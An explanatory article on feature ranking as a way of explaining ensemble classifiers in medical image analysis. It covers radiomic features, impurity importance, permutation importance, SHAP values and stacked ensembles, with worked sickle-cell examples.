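# Feature ranking as an explanation of ensemble classifiers in medical image analysis

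## From a medical image to an ensemble's prediction

Feature ranking is a way of explaining a classifier, a program that assigns each case to a class such as "normal cell" or "sickle cell". A ranking scores each input by how much the classifier's predictions depend on it, then lists the inputs in order of score. In medical image analysis, the inputs are often measured features, which are numbers that a fixed formula computes from a region of an image, such as the roundness of a blood cell or the average brightness of a tumour. Researchers mostly use ranking when the classifier is an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, because a person can rarely trace how an ensemble gets from its inputs to a prediction.

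Computing many features from medical scans and using them for prediction is called radiomics. *Radiomics in Medical Imaging* (Neha and Shukla, 2026) describes uses that range from grading tumours to assessing how they respond to therapy. Researchers who study blood cells under the microscope follow much the same steps, but they usually don't use the term. In *Sickle-cell disease diagnosis support selecting the most appropriate machine learning method*, Petrović, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2020) sorted red cells in photographs of blood smears into normal cells, sickle cells and cells with other deformities. They used 2,695 cells, each labelled by a specialist.

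### Outlining the cell or lesion

The first step is segmentation, which marks the pixels that belong to the cell or lesion and outputs a mask. *Image biomarker standardisation initiative* (Zwanenburg, Leger and colleagues, 2016), the reference manual of an international collaboration on radiomic measurements, defines a mask as a grid with a 1 at every position inside the region and a 0 everywhere else. In a scan, the positions are voxels, the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels.

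An expert can draw the outline by hand, but this is slow and the results vary between experts. A program can also find the outline, and in radiomics that program is now commonly a U-Net, a neural network that labels each position in an image. The sickle-cell study used older tools. Its software automatically picked a brightness threshold to separate cells from background, smoothed away noise, deleted specks and traced the remaining edges. Where cells overlapped, it fitted ellipses to separate their shared outline.

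Every number calculated later depends on this outline. Neha and Shukla warn that even slightly expanding or shrinking a lesion's border can substantially change its shape and texture features.

### Measuring it

The simplest shape features compare the region with a circle:

circularity = 4π × area / perimeter²

A circle of radius r has area πr² and perimeter 2πr, so its circularity is 1. Any other outline encloses less area for its perimeter and has a lower circularity. A square has a circularity of about 0.79, and an ellipse three times as long as it is wide has about 0.66. The sickle-cell study measured perimeter by counting boundary pixels, so even a good circle on its pixel grid will differ slightly from 1. The aspect ratio is the length of the long axis of an ellipse fitted to the cell, divided by the length of its short axis. It is 1 for the circle and 3 for the ellipse. The two features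 overlap, since stretching a cell raises its aspect ratio and lowers its circularity, but a ragged edge lowers circularity and barely changes the aspect ratio.

The basic colour feature is the mean channel value. A colour photograph stores separate red, green and blue intensities for every pixel. The mean blue value of a cell is the average blue intensity of the pixels inside its mask. Most scans have a single channel, so radiomics uses the mean intensity instead.

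A mean ignores arrangement: shuffling the pixels of a cell leaves it unchanged. Texture features describe the arrangement, and many of them start from the grey-level co-occurrence matrix, a table of how often each pair of grey levels occurs side by side. Zwanenburg and colleagues illustrate it with a patch of sixteen pixels and four grey levels:

```
1 2 2 3
1 2 3 3
4 2 4 1
4 1 2 3
```

Each row contains three horizontal neighbour pairs, which makes twelve in all. Levels 1 and 2 sit next to each other three times. Counting every pair in both directions gives a symmetric matrix whose entries add up to 24:

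| Grey level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **2** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| **3** | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **4** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each entry by 24 turns the counts into probabilities p(i, j), where i and j are the two grey levels. The contrast is then

contrast = Σ (i − j)² p(i, j)

which is the average squared difference between neighbours. Of the twelve pairs, two have equal levels and add nothing. Six differ by one level and add 6, two differ by two levels and add 8, and two differ by three levels and add 18. The total is 32, and 32 / 12 ≈ 2.67. More than half of it comes from the two places where a 1 touches a 4, so a few sharp boundaries inside a lesion can dominate its contrast. A uniform patch would score 0.

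The matrix depends on how many grey levels the software groups the raw intensities into, and on the direction and distance in which it looks for neighbours. The word "contrast" does not reveal these choices, which are one reason feature lists get long. The sickle-cell study computed five co-occurrence features at three distances and four angles, giving 60 numbers. Two further texture statistics, 41 shape features, and the mean and standard deviation of nine colour channels brought the total to 121 features per cell. Radiomics often adds features computed after passing the image through a filter such as a wavelet transform. Neha and Shukla rate these filtered features low for interpretability and rate shape and simple intensity features high, so a clinician learns more when a shape or simple intensity feature ranks first than when a filtered one does.

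Unlike a measured feature, a deep feature is a number from inside a neural network, with no formula that a person would recognise. However, *An AI-enabled tool for quantifying overlapping red blood cell sickling dynamics* (2026), which presents a deep-learning system for cells in microfluidic channels, argues that thresholding and hand-made shape measures lack robustness across patients and imaging conditions. A classifier that uses measured features may therefore give up some robustness in exchange for inputs that people can understand.

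### From measurements to one tree

After measurement, each cell is a labeled row of 121 numbers. The sickle-cell researchers trained their models on 70% of the rows and kept the other 30% as held-out data, which they used only for testing.

Most ensembles in this field are built from decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of comparisons, each between one feature and a threshold. In an invented example, the first comparison is whether a cell's aspect ratio exceeds 1.5. If it does, the cell reaches a leaf, an end point of the tree, with the label "sickle". If it does not, a second comparison labels the cell "normal" if its circularity is above 0.85 and "other" if it is not. A cell with an aspect ratio of 1.2 and a circularity of 0.7 is labelled "other" because of those two comparisons alone.

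To grow a tree, the training algorithm searches the features and thresholds for the single split that best separates the classes. It divides the training cases at that split and repeats the search within each part until it meets a stopping rule, such as a minimum number of cases per leaf. It never revises an earlier split. The resulting tree is easy to inspect, but Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Point Prediction* that small changes to the training data can change a tree's structure markedly, so conclusions about which variables matter may depend on the sample. Single trees also tend to overfit, meaning that they fit chance patterns in the training data and do worse on new cases.

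### Combining trees, and combining other models

A random forest deals with this fragility by growing many different trees. Each tree trains on its own bootstrap sample, a random draw from the training cases with replacement, so some cases appear more than once and others not at all. At each split, the algorithm considers only a random subset of the features. The forest outputs the class that most of its trees predict, though some software averages the trees' class probabilities instead. Combining the trees cancels many of their mistakes because different trees make different ones.

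Extra trees, or extremely randomised trees, choose their splits more randomly. For each feature under consideration, the algorithm draws a threshold at random instead of searching for the best one, then keeps the best of these random splits. In the standard version, every tree trains on all the training cases.

Gradient boosting builds its trees in sequence, training each new tree on the error left by the earlier ones. If the correct value is 1 and the first tree predicts 0.6, the second tree's target is the missing 0.4. If the second tree predicts 0.25, the third tree's target is 0.15. The ensemble's prediction is the sum of the trees' outputs. The two-hundredth tree only corrects the sum of the first 199, so reading it alone would be almost pointless, whereas a tree from a random forest is a classifier by itself, though a mediocre one.

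Ensembles can also mix types of model. In *Enhancing Generalization in Sickle Cell Disease Diagnosis through Ensemble Methods*, Petrović, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues (2026) tried combinations of two to seven classifiers, including trees, forests and a small neural network, and joined them in two ways.

An ensemble can combine its models' predictions by voting. In an unweighted vote, every model counts equally and the ensemble predicts the most frequent class. A weighted vote gives more weight to models that have proved more reliable. If two models with weights of 0.2 each output "sickle" and one with a weight of 0.6 outputs "normal", the unweighted result is "sickle" and the weighted result is "normal".

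The other way is stacking, which replaces the fixed voting rule with another model. This model trains on a table of the first models' predictions, with one row per case and one column per model, together with the correct labels. It can learn patterns that no fixed weights capture, such as one classifier being reliable for sickle cells and poor for everything else.

Stacking complicates feature ranking because the final model's inputs are other models' outputs. Ranking those inputs would rank the classifiers rather than measured features such as circularity or colour. Ranking the measured features requires treating the whole stack as a single model and relating its original inputs to its final output. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, found little work at that time on explaining boosting or stacking.

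### Why one tree is readable and three hundred are not

A case takes one path through a tree, and *Optimizing Local Explanations in Private Tree Ensembles* (2026) treats that path, from the root to a leaf, as the explanation of the prediction. A small tree is readable as a whole, too. It contains exactly as many rules as it has leaves, as *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) notes, which makes the number of leaves a fair measure of how much there is to read. (A single tree with several hundred leaves is no pleasure either.)

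The best random forest in the 2020 sickle-cell study had 300 trees, so each cell follows 300 paths, one per tree. Suppose 190 of them end in "sickle" and 110 in "normal". The 190 paths reach "sickle" through different tests. One may require an aspect ratio above 1.5, another may require an aspect ratio above 1.7 and a certain texture value, and a third may not use aspect ratio at all. The forest predicts "sickle" because most of the paths end there, and no single rule in the forest accounts for the prediction.

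Leo Breiman, who developed the random forest in its modern form, called the inside of a 100-tree forest a "tangled web". In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from survey data. A single tree with four rules accounted for 28% of the variation in income on new data (an R² of 0.28). A boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each six levels deep, accounted for 55%, but writing it out takes 32,000 rules. At that rate, 300 such trees would need 19,200.

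A model is opaque in this sense when it has too many thresholds for anyone to hold in mind, even though anyone with the file can print them all. There is sometimes an option between four rules and 32,000. Liu and colleagues also extracted ten rules from their ensemble that together reached an R² of 0.50.

A feature ranking shortens the model much more, reducing the 300 trees to 121 scores and discarding the paths. Mairhöfer and colleagues object to this loss of information in importance scores generally, and also in SHAP values, which credit each feature with a share of one prediction. If aspect ratio ranks first, a reader learns that the predictions depend heavily on it, but not at what value a cell begins to count as a sickle cell or which other features must also indicate one.

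### Ranking, selecting and testing

Feature ranking explains an existing model without changing it. It is easy to confuse with feature selection, which also ends in a list of notable features but produces a different, smaller model.

Neha and Shukla divide feature selection methods by their relation to the model. Filter methods score each feature against the labels before any model is trained, for example by mutual information, a measure of how strongly two quantities depend on each other. Wrapper methods train the model on different subsets of features and keep the subset that performs best. Embedded methods select features during training. The LASSO, for example, is a linear model with a penalty that pushes many coefficients to exactly zero. All of these methods have to select features using only the training data. Selecting features on the full dataset before splitting it lets the test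 cases influence the model and inflates its apparent performance.

A ranking can be used to select features, which is probably where much of the confusion between ranking and selection starts. In their 2020 study, Petrović and colleagues ranked the features of their random forest, then trained new forests on the top feature, the top two and so on, and got the best result with fifteen. But the original forest may also have used features outside the fifteen. For instance, the fifteen include aspect ratio but not eccentricity. The study defines eccentricity as the exact reciprocal of aspect ratio, so a tree could divide the cells in the same way with either.

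A statistical test of whether a feature differs between diseases does not involve a classifier. The Mann–Whitney test, for example, checks whether the values in one group tend to be higher than those in another. A feature can have a tiny p-value even if the classifier does not use it, because another feature separates the groups better. A classifier can also use features that show no significant difference in such a test. For example, if the cells in one class are either large and pale or small and dark, the two classes may have the same average size and colour, but a tree that splits on both features can still tell them apart.

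*EMFE* (2026) reports both a feature ranking and significance tests for a malaria-cell classifier that uses five measured features. The ranking used permutation importance, the loss of accuracy when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. The saturation of coloured spots in the cell scored more than seven times as high as the next feature. The Mann–Whitney tests compared correctly and incorrectly classified cells within each true class, rather than cells from different diseases. All five features were significant (p < 0.0001), so the dominance of one feature in the classifier could not be inferred from the p-values alone.

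### The whole dataset or one prediction

Explanations can also be global, describing the model over a whole dataset, or local, describing one prediction. For a single tree, the complete set of rules is the global explanation, and the path that one case follows is a local one. For an ensemble, permutation importance ranks the features globally, while SHAP values give a local ranking for each case, which researchers can average into a global one.

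Global and local explanations can differ without either being wrong. If aspect ratio determines the classification of 95 cells out of 100 and a texture feature determines the other five, aspect ratio will lead the global ranking by a wide margin, but it will not explain why the model classified those five cells as it did. The ranking in the 2020 sickle-cell study is global, so a haematologist who doubts the forest's classification of a particular cell would need a local explanation.

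## How the importance scores are computed

Most rankings of tree ensembles use permutation importance, SHAP values or impurity importance. Impurity importance adds up how well a feature's splits separated the classes during training. These scores can rank the same forest's features differently, so calling a feature "the most important" means little unless the study states which score it used.

### Impurity importance

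A group of cells is pure if they all belong to one class. Gini impurity measures how far a group is from that:

Gini impurity = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of the group that belongs to a class, and the sum runs over the classes. Duke University's course notes *random forests* derive the same formula as an error rate. If a program labels each cell at random, in proportion to the group's class shares, Gini impurity is how often the label is wrong. It is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mix of two classes.

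Take an invented group of 100 training cells, 60 normal and 40 sickle. Its impurity is 1 − 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.48. A split on aspect ratio then divides it:

| Group | Normal | Sickle | Gini impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cells | 60 | 40 | 0.48 |
| Low aspect ratio | 57 | 3 | 0.095 |
| High aspect ratio | 3 | 37 | 0.13875 |

The low group holds 60% of the cells and the high group 40%, so the average impurity after the split is 0.6 × 0.095 + 0.4 × 0.13875 = 0.1125. The split lowers impurity by 0.3675, and this reduction counts toward aspect ratio's importance score.

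Now suppose the tree splits the high group again, on mean blue value, and sets apart a small group of three normal cells and one sickle cell from 36 sickle cells. Impurity in that branch falls from 0.13875 to 0.0375, a reduction of 0.10125. Only 40 of the 100 cells ever reach this split, so it counts at a weight of 0.4 and adds 0.0405 to the score of mean blue value. In general, for a feature k in one tree,

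impurity importance of k = Σ (cells at the split / all training cells) × (reduction in impurity)

where the sum runs over every split on k. A forest's score is the average over its trees. Software often rescales the scores to add up to 1, which here gives aspect ratio 0.90 and mean blue value 0.10.

The score takes almost no extra computation, because the training algorithm has already calculated every reduction to choose its splits. Boosting software offers a similar score called gain, which adds up reductions in the training loss. A cruder score, the split count, is the number of times the trees split on a feature. In the example, aspect ratio and mean blue value would have the same split count.

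Impurity importance favours features with many possible cut-offs. At each split, the algorithm tries every cut-off of every candidate feature and keeps the best. A yes/no feature has one cut-off, while a continuous feature with a different value in each of 120 cells has 119. The best of 119 useless cut-offs usually looks better than a single useless one. The problem is worse for unordered categories, because four categories can be divided into two groups in seven ways, and twenty categories in 524,287 ways.

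Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, measured the bias in impurity scores on simulated data. Each dataset had 120 cases and five features, one continuous and the others with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one experiment, a coin flip determined each case's class, independently of the features. Over 1,000 datasets, the continuous feature and the features with many categories still got far higher impurity scores than the two-category feature. In another experiment, only the two-category feature was informative, with a 30% chance of a given class in one category and a 70% chance in the other. Its average score was barely higher than when it was uninformative, and the ranking failed to identify it as the informative feature.

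This bias should be mild in a ranking of measured features alone. Circularity, contrast and mean blue value are all continuous and take nearly as many values as there are cells, so the bias favors none of them much over the others. It matters more when a study ranks a patient's sex or a yes/no clinical finding alongside a hundred radiomic features.

The other weakness, which affects every feature, is that the score is computed on the training cases, where a split never raises impurity, even if it splits on random numbers. If a tree grows until every leaf is pure, its impurity reductions must add up to the impurity it started with, whatever the features are. If 121 columns of random numbers replaced the sickle-cell features, a fully grown tree would still divide the whole 0.48 among those columns.

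Li, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, proved a limit on how much credit such noise features can collect. (MDI, mean decrease in impurity, is another name for impurity importance.) On average, their total is at most

C × d × log(np) / m

where d is the maximum depth of the trees, m the minimum number of cases in a leaf, n the number of cases, p the number of features and C a constant. Doubling the minimum leaf size halves the limit. Doubling the number of features hardly changes it, since p sits inside a logarithm. The proof assumes that the noise features are independent of the useful ones, which is seldom quite true of measurements from one image. Still, the direction is clear enough: deep trees with tiny leaves are the most generous to noise, and random forests usually consist of deep trees with tiny leaves.

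Larger leaves are one remedy. Li and colleagues proposed another, which keeps the same trees but calculates the score on cases that each tree did not train on. They showed that a feature's impurity importance equals the covariance between the true labels and that feature's contribution to the tree's predictions. This covariance is always positive on the training cases for any feature that the tree has split on, but for a noise feature it should be close to zero on unseen cases. In simulations and on a genomic dataset, the corrected score often separated useful features from noise better than the importance measures in standard packages, with an area under the ROC curve 5% to 10% higher.

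Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of the uncorrected score in *Local MDI+*, calling the problem "data snooping". A high value means that the training algorithm relied on the feature to separate the training cells. It doesn't show whether the feature helps with a new patient's cells, which permutation importance tests more directly.

### Permutation importance

Breiman published the procedure in 2001 in *Random Forests*, together with the random forest itself. Shuffling the aspect ratios of 100 cells gives each cell the aspect ratio of some other cell. The column keeps its mean and range, so the model still receives plausible values, but they are no longer related to the cells. If accuracy falls, the model was relying on aspect ratio.

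Breiman estimated a random forest's error without separate test data by using the cases left out of each tree's training. Each tree is trained on a bootstrap sample, which leaves out about 37% of the training cases. These are the tree's out-of-bag cases. In a forest of 300 trees, about 110 are not trained on a given cell, and their majority vote is used to predict its class. The share of cells these votes get wrong is the forest's out-of-bag error rate. Breiman cites earlier evidence that this estimate is as accurate as one from a test set as large as the training set. It tends to be slightly too high, since only about a third of the trees vote on each case.

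For one feature, the original procedure runs as follows:

1. After growing a tree, shuffle the feature's values among that tree's out-of-bag cases.
2. Run the altered cases down the tree and record the class it predicts for each.
3. When all the trees are done, take the majority of these votes for each case and compare it with the true label.
4. Report how much higher the error rate is than the ordinary out-of-bag rate, as a percentage.

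In one of Breiman's examples, a forest classified 435 members of the US Congress as Republicans or Democrats from their votes on 16 issues. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error rate. Breiman then trained a new forest on that vote alone, and its test error was 4.3%, about the same as with all 16. This retraining showed that the vote was enough by itself, whereas the shuffling had shown only that the full forest depended on it.

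Software now commonly shuffles held-out data after training is finished, which works for any model. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the documentation of a widely used Python library, defines the score of feature j as

i = s − (1/K) Σ sₖ

where s is the model's accuracy on the intact data and sₖ its accuracy after the k-th of K shuffles of feature j. Suppose a model classifies 93 of 100 held-out cells correctly. After five separate shuffles of aspect ratio, it gets 78, 80, 79, 77 and 81 right. The average is 79, so the score is 0.93 − 0.79 = 0.14.

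In Breiman's version, the same result is a 200% increase in errors, from 7 to 21. A weaker model whose correct cells fell from 70 to 56 would also score 0.14 by subtraction, but its errors would rise by only 47%. Both versions rank the features of a single model in the same order, but they can differ on which of two models depends more on aspect ratio.

The five results differ because each shuffle is random. Their standard deviation is about 0.014, a tenth of the score, so variation between shuffles could not explain this drop. scikit-learn's worked example uses 30 shuffles and lists only features whose average score exceeds twice the standard deviation. That filter accounts only for variation from shuffling, not for variation from the choice of held-out cells or from retraining the model.

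A user can also shuffle a feature's values in the training data instead of held-out data, but the score then means something different. A model that has memorised its training cases may lose a lot of accuracy on them when a feature is shuffled, even if that feature is useless for new cases. The scikit-learn documentation recommends held-out data for finding the features that help a model generalise, and describes features that are important only on the training data as a possible cause of overfitting.

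In a random forest, out-of-bag cases are a good substitute for a held-out set. Standard extra trees have no out-of-bag cases, since every tree trains on all the cases, so they need a held-out set. In microscopy, if one patient's smear supplied fifty cells, a random draw puts some of them in the training data and leaves others out. The model has then already trained on cells with the same patient, stain and camera as the held-out or out-of-bag cells, and the scores can be too high for a feature that mostly identifies the smear. Keeping all of a patient's cells on the same side of the split avoids this.

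A feature's importance score depends on how the model's performance is measured. Suppose a model is tested on 100 held-out cells, 5 of which are sickle cells. It classifies every normal cell correctly and finds 4 of the 5 sickle cells, so its accuracy is 0.99. After a texture feature is shuffled, the model still classifies every normal cell correctly but misses all 5 sickle cells. Accuracy drops to 0.95, so the feature's score is only 0.04. Sensitivity, the share of sickle cells that the model finds, drops from 0.8 to 0, so by that measure the score is 0.80. The feature is indispensable to a clinician looking for sickle cells, but a ranking by accuracy could easily place it below features that matter for normal cells.

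The choice of measure can change a ranking even when the numbers are less extreme. In scikit-learn's example, a model predicts the progression of diabetes, and the patient's sex passes the filter when the measure is R² or squared error but not when it is percentage error. Researchers who study sickle cells face the same choice. In 2026, Petrović and colleagues compared their ensembles with an earlier gradient boosting classifier on two measures, F1-score (87.32%) and "SDS-score" (89.51%), and either could be used to compute permutation importance.

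Accuracy also doesn't measure changes in confidence. If a shuffle lowers the predicted probability of "sickle" for a true sickle cell from 0.95 to 0.55, the cell still counts as correctly classified. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) writes the score more generally as the increase in any loss function, and a loss based on the predicted probabilities would reflect this drop.

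According to scikit-learn, permutation importance is not biased towards features with many cut-offs, but simulations by Strobl and colleagues support this only on average. Their useless features all had mean scores near zero, whatever their number of categories, but the scores of features with many categories varied much more between datasets. Since a study has one dataset, a useless feature could rank first in it. With 120 cases and an informative feature that shifted the chance of a class only from 45% to 55%, the standard forest ranked that feature first in 19% of runs, about what picking one of the five features at random would achieve. When the shift was from 30% to 70%, it did so in 93% of runs. An alternative forest, which chose features by significance tests and sampled cases without replacement, succeeded in 37% and 99% of runs, respectively.

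Computing the scores takes one pass over the data for each shuffle of each feature, so 121 features shuffled five times each require 605 passes. The 2020 sickle-cell study held out roughly 809 cells, which brings the total to about 490,000 predictions. A forest can make these quickly, and it doesn't need to be retrained.

A permutation score measures a feature's importance to one particular model. The scikit-learn documentation warns that a feature of low importance to a bad model may be very important to a good one, so it makes sense to check the model's held-out accuracy before reading its ranking. Hooker and Mentch raise the more basic objection that shuffling correlated features creates cases that cannot exist, such as a cell three times as long as it is wide with near-perfect circularity.

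### SHAP values

SHAP values are based on a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a joint payoff fairly among the players of a cooperative game. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the payoff when they join. A player's share is the average of this credit over every possible order of joining. For a classifier, the players are the features and the payoff is the model's output for one case.

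Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, illustrate it with a small model that predicts a risk score from two symptoms:

| | No cough | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| **No fever** | 0 | 10 |
| **Fever** | 0 | 90 |

With equal numbers of people in the four cells of the table, the average prediction is 25. The prediction for a patient with both symptoms is 90, so there are 65 points to divide between the two symptoms.

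Suppose cough joins first. Among people with a cough the average prediction is 50, so cough gets 50 − 25 = 25 points. Adding fever raises the prediction to 90, so fever gets 40. If fever joins first, the average among people with a fever is 45, so fever gets 20 and cough gets the remaining 45. Averaging the two orders gives cough (25 + 45) / 2 = 35 and fever (40 + 20) / 2 = 30, which add up to 65.

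For M features, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The term f(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known, and |S| is the number of features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features, this fraction is always 1/2, as in the example.

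Lundberg and colleagues defend the rule with a uniqueness result. They require that the shares add up to the prediction minus the average, that a missing feature get no share, and that a feature's share never fall when the model changes to give that feature a larger effect. Only SHAP values meet all three requirements, given their definition of f(S). They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the credit in a simpler version of the model, in which fever and cough together raised the risk from 20 to 80 but neither had any effect alone. The most common answer was 30 points each, which matches SHAP. This is mild support at best, since two symptoms with identical roles are the easiest possible case.

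**The tree algorithm.** Computing the formula directly is infeasible for the sickle-cell forest because, with 121 features, there are 2¹²⁰ sets S (more than 10³⁶) to consider for each feature. TreeSHAP avoids checking them all by using the structure of the trees.

To calculate f(S) for a cell and a single set of features S, the algorithm starts at the root of a tree. If a split uses a feature in S, the algorithm follows the branch that matches the cell's value. If the feature is not in S, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cells that went that way. For example, if 60 of 100 training cells went left, the left branch gets a weight of 0.6. f(S) is the sum of the weighted values of all the leaves the algorithm reaches.

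Repeating this for every set would still take far too long. However, whether a cell reaches a leaf at the end of ten splits depends on at most ten of the 121 features. TreeSHAP therefore passes through the tree once and tracks, for each path, the proportion of sets of each size that would lead down it. It tracks each size separately because the weights in the formula depend on size. At each leaf, it uses these proportions to credit the features on the path. The SHAP values of a sum of models are the sums of the individual models' SHAP values, so the algorithm can process each tree separately and add or average the results.

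The running time is proportional to T × L × D² for T trees with up to L leaves and a maximum depth of D, so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues report that it took 0.08 seconds to explain a boosted model with 100 features and 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the D² factor to D.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of these methods, distinguishes two versions of TreeSHAP, which handle "unknown" features differently. The path-dependent version, described above, uses weights from the training cases at each split. The interventional version fills in the unknown features with values from a set of reference cases, runs the model on each completed case and averages the predictions. According to *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023), the path-dependent version approximates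 the intended conditional averages only imperfectly, and its values depend on the internal structure of the trees. The interventional version depends only on the model's inputs and outputs. Two forests that give identical predictions for every possible cell therefore get identical interventional SHAP values if the reference cases are the same, but their path-dependent values can differ. Because the choice of version can change the feature ranking, a study that reports only "SHAP values" without naming the version is incomplete.

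**From single predictions to a ranking.** The fever and cough model gives these values for its four kinds of patient:

| Fever | Cough | Prediction | SHAP value of fever | SHAP value of cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | −10 | −15 |
| No | Yes | 10 | −30 | +15 |
| Yes | No | 0 | +10 | −35 |
| Yes | Yes | 90 | +30 | +35 |

In each row, 25 plus the two SHAP values equals the prediction. The plain average of either column is 0, because the positive and negative values cancel. Rankings use the average of the absolute values instead, which is 20 for fever and 25 for cough. Taking absolute values removes the signs, so the ranking doesn't show whether a cough raises or lowers the predicted risk.

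A classifier that sorts blood cells into three classes has a separate set of SHAP values for each class, so a feature may rank high for "sickle" and low for "other". SHAP values are usually in units of probability for a random forest, but often in log-odds for a boosted classifier (the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability), so a value of 0.3 from one is not comparable with 0.3 from the other.

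### One small model under all three scores

The same model shows how the scores can differ. We assume that the true risks equal the predictions and the tree splits on cough first. The variance of the risks, which replaces Gini impurity when the target is a number, starts at 1,425. Splitting on cough removes 625, and splitting the people with a cough on fever removes the other 800. Permutation importance is the expected rise in squared error after shuffling a feature's values.

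| Score | Cough | Fever | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity importance | 625 | 800 | Splits on the feature separated the training cases well |
| Permutation importance | 2,050 | 1,600 | The finished model makes larger errors when the feature's values are wrong |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 25 | 20 | The feature moves predictions far from the average |

Impurity importance ranks fever above cough, although cough has the larger effect because it does everything that fever does and adds 10 points by itself. Most of the risk comes from having both symptoms, and impurity importance credits the combination to the lower split, which here is fever. In the simpler model, where cough does not add the 10 points and the tree splits on fever first, cough scores 800 and fever 400. Increasing cough's effect has therefore reduced its score from 800 to 625. Lundberg and colleagues call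 this inconsistency and consider it a reason to reject both impurity importance and split counts. Over hundreds of randomised trees, a feature will sometimes be the upper split and sometimes the lower one, which should reduce the effect but is not guaranteed to eliminate it.

Permutation importance and SHAP agree here, but they can differ because SHAP values are computed from the model's predictions without using the true labels. Suppose a model has learned to associate a bluish stain with sickle cells because one hospital supplied most of the sickle cells in the training data. On smears from a new hospital, the mean blue value would still affect the predictions and have large SHAP values. Its permutation importance there would be near zero or even negative, since shuffling a misleading feature does not lower accuracy and may raise it. The SHAP ranking is therefore more useful for finding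 out what drives the model's output, and the permutation ranking for finding out what its accuracy depends on.

Liang and colleagues argue that SHAP and TreeSHAP can miss the features that carry the signal and can produce misleading rankings. Their own method converts each tree into an equivalent linear model and reads each feature's contribution from the coefficients. On twelve benchmark datasets, the features it selected gave predictions about 10% better on average than those selected by existing methods. This is good evidence for using the method to find predictive features, but weaker evidence that TreeSHAP misdescribes the model, because a model can depend on a feature that carries no signal, and an accurate description of that model would include the feature.

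All three scores are averages over trees or cases, and they can take more trees to stabilize than the predictions do. Porvatov, Dukhovny and Lange (2026), in *How Many Trees in a Random Forest?*, advise tuning a forest for accuracy first and then adding trees until the importance scores are stable.

### Voting and stacked ensembles

The discussion so far covers forests and boosted models, which combine their trees by a fixed rule. When an ensemble joins different kinds of model, averaging the rankings from each base model gives an unreliable ranking for the whole ensemble. The size of the error depends on how the ensemble combines its models.

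The easiest case is soft voting, which averages predicted probabilities. *Advancing Tabular Stroke Modelling Through a Novel Hybrid Architecture and Feature-Selection Synergy* (2025) combines five models for predicting strokes with the weights 0.1, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The ensemble's probability is a weighted sum, so its SHAP values are the same weighted sum of the base models' SHAP values, as long as all of them are in units of probability and use the same reference cases. If a feature adds 0.10 to the prediction of a model weighted 0.3, 0.20 to the prediction of a model weighted 0.1, and nothing to the others, it adds 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.05 to the ensemble's prediction. An unweighted average over the five models would give 0.06. Mean absolute SHAP values do not add up this way, because a feature may push two models in opposite directions, so the models' values have to be combined for each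 prediction before taking absolute values and averaging over predictions.

Majority voting can make the individual models' feature rankings misleading as an explanation of the ensemble. Suppose two of three classifiers use only shape features and always agree with each other, while the third uses only texture features. Texture features fill the third model's ranking but never affect the outcome, because the other two models always outvote it. *Building Classifiers to Predict the Start of Glucose-Lowering Pharmacotherapy* (2015) encountered this problem in an ensemble of linear models, each of which has features that are simple to rank by their coefficients. The vote made the ensemble nonlinear, so the study averaged the coefficients across all the models and ranked features by those averages. It presents the result as an approximation, which is fair because the averaged coefficients describe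 a linear model that resembles the ensemble but does not vote.

In stacking, the combining model learns from data how much weight to give each base model, and these weights are hard to guess. In *Regularized Meta-Learning for Improved Generalization* (2026), a linear combining model gave a weight of 0.164 to a base model with an average error of 9.37 and only 0.147 to a more accurate one with an error of 9.29. A model that makes unusual mistakes can contribute more to the ensemble than a slightly better model whose predictions duplicate those of the others. Weighting the base models' feature rankings by accuracy would therefore not recover each model's real influence.

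A base model's prediction can even push the ensemble's prediction in the opposite direction. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) stacked five neural networks to predict mortality from US health survey data. When one of these networks predicted a high risk, the combined prediction went down. A feature that raised the risk in that network would therefore have lowered the ensemble's prediction through that network, and the network's own feature ranking would not show this.

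Impurity scores are also hard to compare between forests that use separate feature groups. Suppose one forest uses the 41 shape features of the sickle-cell data and another uses only the mean red, green and blue values. Each forest's scores add up to 1, even if the forest is hardly better than guessing. The best of the three colour features must therefore score at least 0.33, while the best shape feature might score 0.12, but this difference doesn't show which feature matters more. Multiplying the scores by the combining model's weights is of limited help, because a colour feature's score is its share of what the colour forest learned, which may be very little.

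*XStacking* (2025) describes a stack as a nested black box. Permutation importance can score the stack's features without examining its internal workings. The user keeps all the trained models fixed and shuffles one column in the held-out table of measured features. Every base model that uses the feature receives the same shuffled column, and their new predictions go to the combining model. The feature's score is the accuracy the final classifier loses compared with its accuracy on the intact table. Because the whole ensemble makes the predictions, the score takes into account learned weights, including negative ones, and votes. The unit is the same for every feature, whether it went into the shape model, the colour model or both.

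The shuffle needs held-out cases that neither layer has used. The stroke study trained its combining model on predictions that each base model had made for cases outside its own training folds, because a base model performs misleadingly well on cases it has already seen. Since the combining model has trained on those cases, the shuffle needs a third set.

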